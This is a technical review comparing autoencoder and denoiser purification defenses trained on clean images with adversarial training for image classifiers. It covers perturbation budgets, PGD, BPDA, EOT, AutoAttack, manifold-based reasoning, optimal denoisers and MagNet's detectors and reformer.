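# Autoencoder defenses trained on clean images compared with adversarial training

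## Adversarial examples, the two kinds of defense and how they are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. With images, the change is usually too faint to notice. For example, a classifier may label a photograph "truck" when it still looks like a dog to a person. Researchers have known since at least 2013 that neural networks have this weakness and have proposed many defenses against it.

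One kind of defense, purification, leaves the classifier unchanged and puts another model in front of it, such as an autoencoder or a diffusion denoiser (a model that learns to make images by removing noise step by step). This model processes every incoming image to remove any perturbation it may contain. Its designers can train it on clean images only, without guessing which attack will be used. The other kind, adversarial training, changes the classifier itself. At each training step, an algorithm attacks the current network, and the network learns from the attacked images.

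An autoencoder is a network in two parts. The encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a code, the decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image, and training adjusts both so as to make the reconstruction loss small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - D(E(x_i))\rVert_2^2$$

The autoencoder's training loss is the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction, averaged over the training set, so training needs no labels. A network with enough capacity could reach zero loss by copying its input, and designers prevent that by restricting the code, for example to fewer numbers than the image has. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted copy of the image, typically with random noise added, and its loss compares the output with the clean original. Adversarial perturbations are not random noise, and the dispute about these defenses is mostly over whether a network trained to remove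 random noise can also remove adversarial perturbations.

### Budgets and the two accuracies

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the usual definition, in which $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if the distance between them is small and the model assigns $x'$ a class other than the true one. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

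A "small" change is one that stays within a set distance of the original image, called the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel channel, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every channel of every pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. (Many papers scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 0.031.) The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes across the whole image.

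The L-infinity and L2 budgets allow quite different changes to an image. CIFAR-10, the standard small test set, has color images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 channel values each. Changing every value by the L-infinity budget of 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But that L2 budget lets an attacker change a single channel value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. A robustness figure therefore means very little unless it is reported with its distance and budget.

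These sizes are conventions. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted L-infinity 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and L-infinity 4/255 for ImageNet, because the true label should stay the same under any change within those limits. Real attackers don't have to stay within them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this kind of limit highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats, but they defend its use because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

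Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Strict robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, and Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Papers instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a specific attack. This figure is an upper bound on strict robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. Weak testing therefore makes a defense look more robust than it is.

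### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights of the classifier and of any purifier. If the defense makes random choices when it runs, the attacker knows how it makes them but not what the next one will be. In a black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most submit images and observe the outputs.

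"Grey-box" has no settled meaning, and Athalye and colleagues complain that researchers use it and related terms for slightly different things. For a purifier in front of a classifier, the useful meaning is an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier. Many favorable results for purification come from this setting, which deserves suspicion. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer must assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and may rely on secrecy only for something easy to replace, like a key. A trained purifier is not easy to replace, so under this principle the defense should not depend on keeping it secret.

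A defense is not robust merely because attacking it is slow. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, so they consider a defense that takes ten seconds to break no more robust than one that takes one second.

### PGD and gradient masking

Most white-box attacks work by turning training around. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss; an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the L-infinity form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

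$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on the current image $x^t$ with true label $y$. For each channel value, the sign of the gradient gives the direction that increases the loss. The attack uses only this sign and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. If a value is then more than $\epsilon$ from its original, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step tens or hundreds of times.

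Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found many separate maxima, nearly all with about the same loss. Based on this, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their version of adversarial training runs the same attack inside the training loop.

PGD is only as good as the gradient it follows. Gradient masking is the situation in which a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust: the adversarial examples are still there, and the search just fails to reach them. Athalye and colleagues describe several causes. A step in the defense may have no usable derivative, as when it rounds values. It may be random, so that a gradient from one run misleads on the next. Or the defense may chain together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes on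 its way back. They also list five symptoms:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker.

Each of these symptoms should be impossible if the gradient attack is working, but their absence is weaker evidence that it is. Researchers proposing new defenses began treating a clean result on this checklist as proof that their defenses did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the symptoms do not cover every case of masking, particularly for defenses that inject random noise.

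### BPDA, EOT and AutoAttack

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass and replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. For a purifier $g$ in front of a classifier $f$ the stand-in can be very crude. Purified images look much like the originals, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can treat the purifier's derivative as that of the identity function:

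$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. An ordinary autoencoder is differentiable from end to end, so the attacker doesn't need this approximation and can compute gradients through the autoencoder and classifier as if they were one network.

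Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker runs the defense several times on the same image, averages the gradients and steps in the average direction:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f(x;r)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x;r_1)+\dots+\nabla_x f(x;r_K)}{K}$$

Here $f(x;r)$ is the defended model's output on image $x$ when its random choices are $r$, and $K$ is the number of runs. Athalye and colleagues used this method on a defense that randomly resized and padded its input, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The defense's designers had called an attack over all the random choices computationally impossible.

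AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) built it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because they found PGD easy to run badly. A fixed step size can stall PGD, and the usual cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient when the network gives one class a probability close to 1. Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that rescaling the network's scores doesn't change. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

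The variety of attacks in AutoAttack affects how robust a model appears. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but only 40.22% under the full set. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published papers, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein added EOT, averaging 20 gradients per step. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that any new defense should pass.

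### Why only an adaptive attack measures a defense

In a grey-box test, the tester runs PGD against the bare classifier, passes the resulting adversarial examples through a purifier, and checks how many the classifier then gets right. If it gets most of them right, the purifier can remove perturbations that weren't designed to survive it. An attacker who knows about the purifier will search for perturbations that still change the predicted class after purification, and the test doesn't measure how hard those are to find.

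Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after a defense is completely specified, with full knowledge of its details and restricted only by the threat model. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

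An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defense properly. By 2020 nearly every defense paper included an adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defenses they selected using only techniques already in the literature. Designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defense, or chosen a loss function that an attacker could fully maximize without causing a misclassification. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones that had failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defense needs its own.

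This is in tension with AutoAttack, which is automated. Measured robustness can also vary widely with the attack used. For one network, whose activation function passes on only the largest values in each layer, the designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once.

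### RobustBench and the defenses it leaves out

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard budgets. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves and accept results from outside adaptive attacks that lower a score. It held more than 120 evaluations when it was published in 2021.

RobustBench's 2021 rules exclude some defenses. A model must have gradients that are generally nonzero, which rules out defenses that quantize their input. Its output must not depend on random choices, and it must not run an optimization loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argued that defenses with these excluded features mostly make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much, and that no standard test evaluates them reliably. They left open the possibility of lifting the rules if such a test appeared.

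The rules make sense, but they affect the two families differently. Adversarial training produces an ordinary deterministic network, which qualifies, as does a plain autoencoder followed by a classifier. A diffusion denoiser that draws fresh noise for each image does not qualify, and neither does a purifier that searches for the best reconstruction at test time. The scores for many clean-only defenses therefore come from their designers or from people who set out to break them, so readers have to check which attack produced each score.

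### Labels and adversarial examples are separate questions

A designer can choose whether training uses labels independently of whether it uses adversarial examples, so all four combinations are possible. People often describe this comparison as unsupervised against supervised defense, which conflates the two choices.

| | Trained on clean images only | Trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
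| **No labels** | A plain autoencoder that minimizes reconstruction loss | Adversarial training on unlabeled images: the attack pushes the network's output away from its output on the clean image, and training pulls it back |
| **Labels** | The design of Bakiskan and colleagues: an encoder learned from clean images, with a decoder and classifier trained on labeled clean images | Standard adversarial training, as in Mądry and colleagues |

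The usual description leaves out the lower left cell, purifiers trained with labels. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) presents a defense that resembles an autoencoder, but in its main design the decoder is trained with the classifier to predict the correct label, not to reconstruct the image. The paper also tests a decoder trained on reconstruction, which puts the purifier in the upper left cell. The classifier behind any purifier still needs labels, so "no labels" can only describe the purifier.

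Standard adversarial training uses each label twice, once in the loss that the attack maximizes and again in the loss that training minimizes. However, Bakiskan and colleagues mention a variant that improves adversarial training with extra unlabeled images, using an existing classifier to predict their labels.

The left column contains the defenses trained only on clean images, and comparing them with adversarial training means comparing columns. If a plain autoencoder does worse than an adversarially trained classifier, the cause could be the missing labels, the missing adversarial examples, or both. Separating their effects requires a comparison that changes one of them at a time.

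### Four points of comparison

Robustness comes first, measured as accuracy under the strongest adaptive attack that anyone has run at a stated budget. Clean accuracy comes next, because most images that a deployed classifier receives are not attacks, and a defense that lowers accuracy on ordinary images may do more harm than good. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists a persistent trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy among the limitations of adversarial training, along with poor scaling to larger models and little protection against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

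The third point is computing: adversarial training runs an attack at every training step, while a purifier adds work for every image the system classifies. The last is performance on larger datasets. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and tiny images. ImageNet has a thousand classes and far more pixels for an attacker to change, and its usual L-infinity budget is half as large, so robust accuracies on the two datasets can't be compared directly.

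## How an autoencoder trained on clean images removes a perturbation

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each channel value. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of it. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2020) describes the shape of that part with a thought experiment. If someone shifts, rotates, enlarges or brightens a photograph slightly, the result still looks natural, so a few continuous adjustments connect each photograph to other natural-looking images. These families of images form a manifold, a smooth and usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

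According to the manifold argument, clean images lie on or near the manifold, and nearly all directions in pixel space lead away from it. A perturbation chosen only to fool a classifier will therefore probably push the image off the manifold. An autoencoder trained on clean images has learned to output images near the manifold, so its reconstruction should be close to the original image, and the classifier should then give its original answer. This reasoning does not depend on how the attacker found the perturbation, which is why clean images seem to be enough for training. The weak point is the claim that the perturbation will probably push the image off the manifold, because an attacker who knows about the autoencoder does not pick directions at random.

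*PurSAMERE* (2026), a paper on purification, distinguishes methods that project an input onto the manifold from methods that move it toward regions where clean data are denser. Autoencoders do some of both, depending on how their designers keep them from copying the input.

### Bottleneck, denoising and variational autoencoders

Let $r(x)=D(E(x))$ be the reconstruction of $x$. The plain autoencoder's loss is then the average of $\lVert x-r(x)\rVert^2$, and its restricted code, or bottleneck, prevents it from simply copying the input. If the code has $k$ numbers, the decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, and training fits that surface to the data. When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best surface is the one that principal component analysis finds. The reconstruction then leaves out small changes at right angles to the surface and reproduces small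 changes along it in full, as *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) describes. A nonlinear autoencoder can preserve different directions for different images, so it can follow a curved manifold.

A denoising autoencoder minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,n}\,\lVert x-r(x+n)\rVert^2,\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $n$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every channel value. It needs no bottleneck, since a network that copied its input would copy the noise too. Alain and Bengio proved that for small $\sigma$ this loss is nearly the same as

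$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-r(x)\rVert^2+\sigma^2\left\lVert\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\right\rVert_F^2\right]$$

The last term is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output value with respect to every input value. It penalizes sensitivity in all directions, while the reconstruction error penalizes insensitivity only in directions in which clean images differ. The network therefore becomes insensitive to changes that move an image off the manifold but stays sensitive to changes along it.

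In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over codes, and the decoder works from a random sample $z$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\left[-\log p(x\mid z)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

The left term is the reconstruction error, which reduces to squared distance if the decoder's output distribution is Gaussian with fixed variance. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the distribution over codes is from a standard Gaussian. Minimizing it keeps the codes of clean images in one region, and the decoder is trained on codes from that region. A perturbed image may still get a code outside it. Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò expect this from a VAE trained without noise, and they recommend adding noise to the training images in *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder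 Reconstructions*.

### A linear example with four pixels

Suppose images have four pixels and every clean image is a uniform gray. The clean images then lie on a line through the origin in the direction $u=(1,1,1,1)/2$. The best autoencoder with a one-number code projects each image onto that line, $r(x)=(u\cdot x)\,u$, which replaces every pixel with the average of the four.

Behind it is a linear classifier that compares the score $w\cdot x$ with a threshold. Let $w=(1,0,0,0)$, so that the classifier looks only at the first pixel. With the autoencoder in front, the score becomes $(w\cdot u)(u\cdot x)$, and the effective weight is

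$$w'=(w\cdot u)\,u=(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.25,\,0.25)$$

Independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel gives the score a standard deviation of $\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2$. The norm $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is 1 before purification and 0.5 after, so the autoencoder halves the effect of random noise. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 both before and after purification, so the autoencoder does not reduce the effect of this attack.

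| | $w=(1,0,0,0)$, bare | with autoencoder | $w=(1,-1,0,0)$, bare | with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation from random noise | $\sigma$ | $0.5\sigma$ | $1.41\sigma$ | 0 |
| Worst shift, L2 budget $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\epsilon$ | $1.41\epsilon$ | 0 |
| Worst shift, L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | 0 |

The attacker can target the bare classifier by altering only the first pixel. When the autoencoder purifies the input first, the attacker instead makes all four pixels slightly lighter, which turns one uniform gray into another. The result is also a clean image, so the autoencoder correctly returns it unchanged.

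The difference between random noise and a chosen perturbation grows with the number of pixels. For $n$ pixels and the same kind of line, projection reduces the effect of random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but leaves the worst L-infinity shift unchanged. Projection can also increase that shift. If the clean images lay along $(2,1,1,1)$ instead, the effective weight for $w=(1,0,0,0)$ would be $(4,2,2,2)/7$, and the worst shift would rise by 43%.

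The weight $w=(1,-1,0,0)$ is the best case for purification. Its score is the difference between the first two pixels, which is zero for every clean image. The weight therefore contributes nothing to clean accuracy, but it lets an attacker shift the score by $2\epsilon$. The projection removes that shift entirely without reducing clean accuracy. Real classifiers may well have many such weights, because training on clean images does little to suppress sensitivity to directions in which those images never vary.

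A projection removes the part of a perturbation that lies in directions along which clean images don't vary, and keeps the rest. A purifier therefore helps more when more of the classifier's weakness lies in the directions that the projection removes.

### What the best denoiser does

For a denoising autoencoder there is an exact answer to what it learns, given enough capacity and data. Let $p(x)$ be the density of clean images and $g_\sigma$ the density of the noise. The noisy image $y=x+n$ has density

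$$p_\sigma(y)=\int g_\sigma(y-x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by how probable each is, so $r(y)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$. Differentiating the Gaussian $g_\sigma(y-x)$ with respect to $y$ brings down a factor of $(x-y)/\sigma^2$, and therefore

$$\sigma^2\,\nabla_y\,p_\sigma(y)=\int (x-y)\,g_\sigma(y-x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

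Dividing both sides by $p_\sigma(y)$ turns the right side into $\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y$. The left side becomes $\sigma^2$ times the gradient of the log density, and so

$$r(y)=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla_y\log p_\sigma(y)$$

This derivation is from Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, who credit the result to Miyasawa (1961). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents it as Tweedie's formula. The gradient of the log density is called the score, which is unrelated to a classifier's score. It points in the direction in which probability density increases fastest, and the best denoiser takes a single step in that direction. Diffusion models learn the score at many noise levels.

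The formula describes the best average response to random noise. Its effect on a chosen perturbation is easiest to see with Gaussian data. Suppose clean images vary with variance $s^2$ around zero in some direction. Noisy images then have variance $s^2+\sigma^2$ in that direction, the score is $-y/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, and

$$r(y)=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,y$$

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the general version, in which the denoiser shrinks each principal direction of the data by its own factor of this form. With $\sigma=0.25$, the factor is 0.94 for $s^2=1$ and 0.14 for $s^2=0.01$. Because the denoiser is linear here, it multiplies a perturbation by the same factors. It removes 86% of a perturbation along a direction where images hardly vary, but only 6% along one where they vary a lot.

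Training with more noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the image. Halving a perturbation in a direction where $s^2=1$ takes $\sigma=1$, which also halves the image's own component in that direction. Neural denoisers are not linear, but they behave similarly near each image. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli report that a certain class of convolutional denoisers acts locally as an approximate projection onto a subspace, which they interpret as the tangent plane to the manifold at that image. The subspace has fewer dimensions when the noise is stronger, so the denoiser discards more of both the perturbation and the image.

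Gaussian data form a single cloud, but images of different classes may form separate clusters. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the best denoiser for a mixture of Gaussians combines one denoiser per cluster, weighting each by the probability that the noisy image came from that cluster. In the simplest case, the clean data take only the values $+1$ and $-1$, equally often, and the best denoiser is $r(y)=\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=0.25$, it maps any input near $+1$ to almost exactly $+1$, which removes small perturbations almost entirely. Halfway between the clusters, however, it multiplies small changes by about 16.

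This case is the most favorable for purification, since an attacker gains almost nothing without getting about halfway to the other cluster. But the denoiser returns the midpoint $y=0$ unchanged because the score is zero there, even though it is the least probable point between the clusters. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) notes more generally that reconstruction error can be small at a minimum of the density as well as at a maximum. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an image is clean, which matters for defenses such as MagNet that use the error to reject suspicious inputs.

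### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold, using images whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated letters from A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, and attacked ordinary classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the nearest image that the generating program could produce. It was almost always the original test image, so the perturbations had left the manifold nearly at right angles. A cruder test on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, gave the same result.

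This is good evidence for the manifold argument, but the test favored it in two ways. The search held the font and the true letter fixed, and a real purifier doesn't know the letter. The attacks also targeted bare classifiers, so the attacker had no reason to stay near the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues then attacked along the manifold. They encoded an image as $z$, and looked for a small change $\zeta$ to the code that maximized the classifier's loss on the decoded image:

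$$\max_{\zeta}\ L\left(f(D(z+\zeta)),\,y\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta$$

An image produced by the attack counts as an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong while the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Since nobody knows that distribution for real images, a separate generative model was trained for each class to keep the label from changing. The attack found such examples on every dataset tested. The changes looked meaningful, such as removing the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover.

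A perfect projection would leave on-manifold adversarial examples unchanged, so no purifier that works by projection can defend against them. Stutz and colleagues argue that these examples are ordinary generalization errors. In their experiments, more training data lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, so the remedy is a better classifier. However, on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually needed larger changes to the pixels, so an attacker may not be able to find many of them within a perturbation limit like 8/255.

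Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found on-manifold errors very close to clean data, though only on a synthetic problem. They trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran PGD, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its own sphere, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

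They also proved that this problem does not depend on the choice of model. If a classifier correctly classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10. The distance is small because, in high dimensions, even a small region of errors is close to almost every other point on the sphere.

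The result disproves the claim that staying on the manifold guarantees safety, but it is weaker evidence about photographs. The manifold argument assumes that the data manifold is low-dimensional, whereas a sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface. For a sphere in 20 dimensions, the same formula would allow an average distance of about 0.52. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors with their attack in fewer than 100 dimensions, although the attack could have missed some.

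### Gaps between the classes

A purifier may also fail to learn the manifold's shape. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) examines defenses such as Defense-GAN, which search for the code whose output from a generative model is closest to the input. The paper assumes that each class has its own manifold and that these manifolds do not touch. The model draws codes from a simple distribution, usually one Gaussian, and a continuous function turns them into images. Because the codes form one connected region, the images must too, so a model that covers all the classes must also produce images that lie between them.

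Their theorem compares the region where the density of the data is above a certain threshold with the corresponding region for the model's outputs. If the classes are far enough apart and the codes come from fewer Gaussians than there are classes, the two regions have different numbers of connected pieces. Some points are therefore likely outputs of the model but unlikely as real data, and a search for the closest output can end at one of them.

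Jang and colleagues tested this on three two-dimensional datasets, shaped like half-moons, spirals and circles. They moved points 0.2 off their manifold at right angles, which should be the easiest case for a purifier, and measured how far from the original point the search ended. With a model that ignored class, the average error was 0.65 on the moons, 1.52 on the spirals and 0.70 on the circles. Leaving the points alone would have given 0.2. Models with one Gaussian per class reduced the errors to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18, so on the spirals even the better purifier left points farther from the originals, on average, than the perturbation had. Some of the error arose because searches started on the wrong manifold and got stuck there.

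The repair uses class labels but no adversarial examples, so it remains a clean-only defense. The topological problem also affects ordinary autoencoders, because a continuous reconstruction function must send some inputs to points between the classes. This rules out a continuous purifier that is correct on every input, but it doesn't show that the failures lie within a small attack budget of a clean image. In the example with two values, the denoiser is continuous and still almost perfect near each value.

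### Attacking the autoencoder and classifier as one network

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, put autoencoders in front of several small classifiers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Without an autoencoder, the classifiers got almost every adversarial example wrong. A denoising autoencoder trained only with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 reduced the error on these examples to between 4.9% and 11.5%. Blurring the images also removed much of the effect, so Gu and Rigazio concluded that the perturbations consisted mostly of fine detail. By the manifold argument, an autoencoder should remove such perturbations if digits vary little in fine detail.

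Gu and Rigazio then attacked each autoencoder and its classifier as one network, looking for the smallest perturbation that would fool it. The average distortion needed was 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone but only 0.038 to 0.051 for the combined networks, so adding the autoencoder had made the system easier to fool. These figures come from autoencoders trained on adversarial examples. Gu and Rigazio reported the same defect in the denoising version trained only on clean images, but gave no numbers for it.

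The linear example doesn't explain this, because the attack minimized L2 distance and an orthogonal projection can never increase the worst L2 shift. A nonlinear autoencoder can increase it, because it may amplify changes at some inputs, as the two-cluster denoiser does at the midpoint. Gu and Rigazio's explanation was that an autoencoder trained without knowledge of the classification task has more blind spots with respect to that task.

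Their experiment shows how misleading a grey-box test can be, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder always reduces robustness. In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran PGD through a plain autoencoder and classifier together. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 20/255, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 30.63% to 71.24%, but at 80/255 accuracy with the autoencoder was only 2.45%. They acknowledge that smaller gradients may explain part of the gain on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 5/255, accuracy rose only from 2.58% to 5.14%.

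## Autoencoder, VAE and GAN defenses under attack

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders trained on clean images as detectors, which reject images that appear to be far from the manifold of clean images, and as a reformer, which moves the remaining images closer to it. The defense does not change the classifier.

### MagNet's detectors and reformer

The simpler detector measures the reconstruction error $\lVert x-r(x)\rVert_p$, using the L1 or L2 distance, and rejects any image whose error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold on clean validation images so that each of these detectors would wrongly reject at most 0.1% of them on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

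A small perturbation may barely change the reconstruction error. For CIFAR-10, MagNet therefore adds detectors that compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. If $P$ and $Q$ are the class probabilities for $x$ and $r(x)$, these detectors compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

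and reject the image if the result is too large. Reconstruction should hardly affect the prediction for a clean image but may well change it for an adversarial one. Classifiers often give the same class a probability close to 1 for both images, which would make the divergence nearly zero. MagNet avoids this by dividing the classifier's raw scores by 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities.

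An image that passes every detector goes through the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. Meng and Chen tested the whole system with several attacks, including the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a wrong class score higher than every other class by a chosen margin. A wider margin requires a larger perturbation, which the detectors are more likely to catch, while the reformer handles small perturbations. On CIFAR-10 the defense was weakest at intermediate margins, but it stopped more than 80% of the attacks at every margin tested.

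At its default settings, the L2 version of this attack reduced the undefended classifiers to 0% accuracy. MagNet scored 99.5% against it on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

These scores come from tests in which the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet's weights, and made no attempt to get past MagNet. Meng and Chen call this a black-box attack, though most authors would call it grey-box. Meng and Chen also counted a rejected adversarial example as a success for the defense, so the scores are not robust accuracies in the usual sense. On CIFAR-10, MagNet scored 99.9% against a one-step attack, well above its accuracy on clean images, which is possible only because rejections count.

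Meng and Chen conceded that MagNet fails if the attacker knows everything. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded. Their answer was to keep several autoencoders and choose one at random for each image, much as a cipher depends on a secret key. To make the autoencoders differ, they trained eight of them together with the loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}(x,r_i(x))-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(r_i(x),\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j(x)\Big)$$

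where MSE is the mean squared error. The left sum rewards accurate reconstruction, and the right sum rewards each autoencoder for differing from the average of all eight.

In MagNet's grey-box test, the attacker knew everything about the defense except the autoencoders' weights. The test simulated this on CIFAR-10 by attacking one of the eight autoencoders and letting MagNet pick one at random. It left out the detectors, because the attack could handle only a single network, and used the smallest margin. Accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%.

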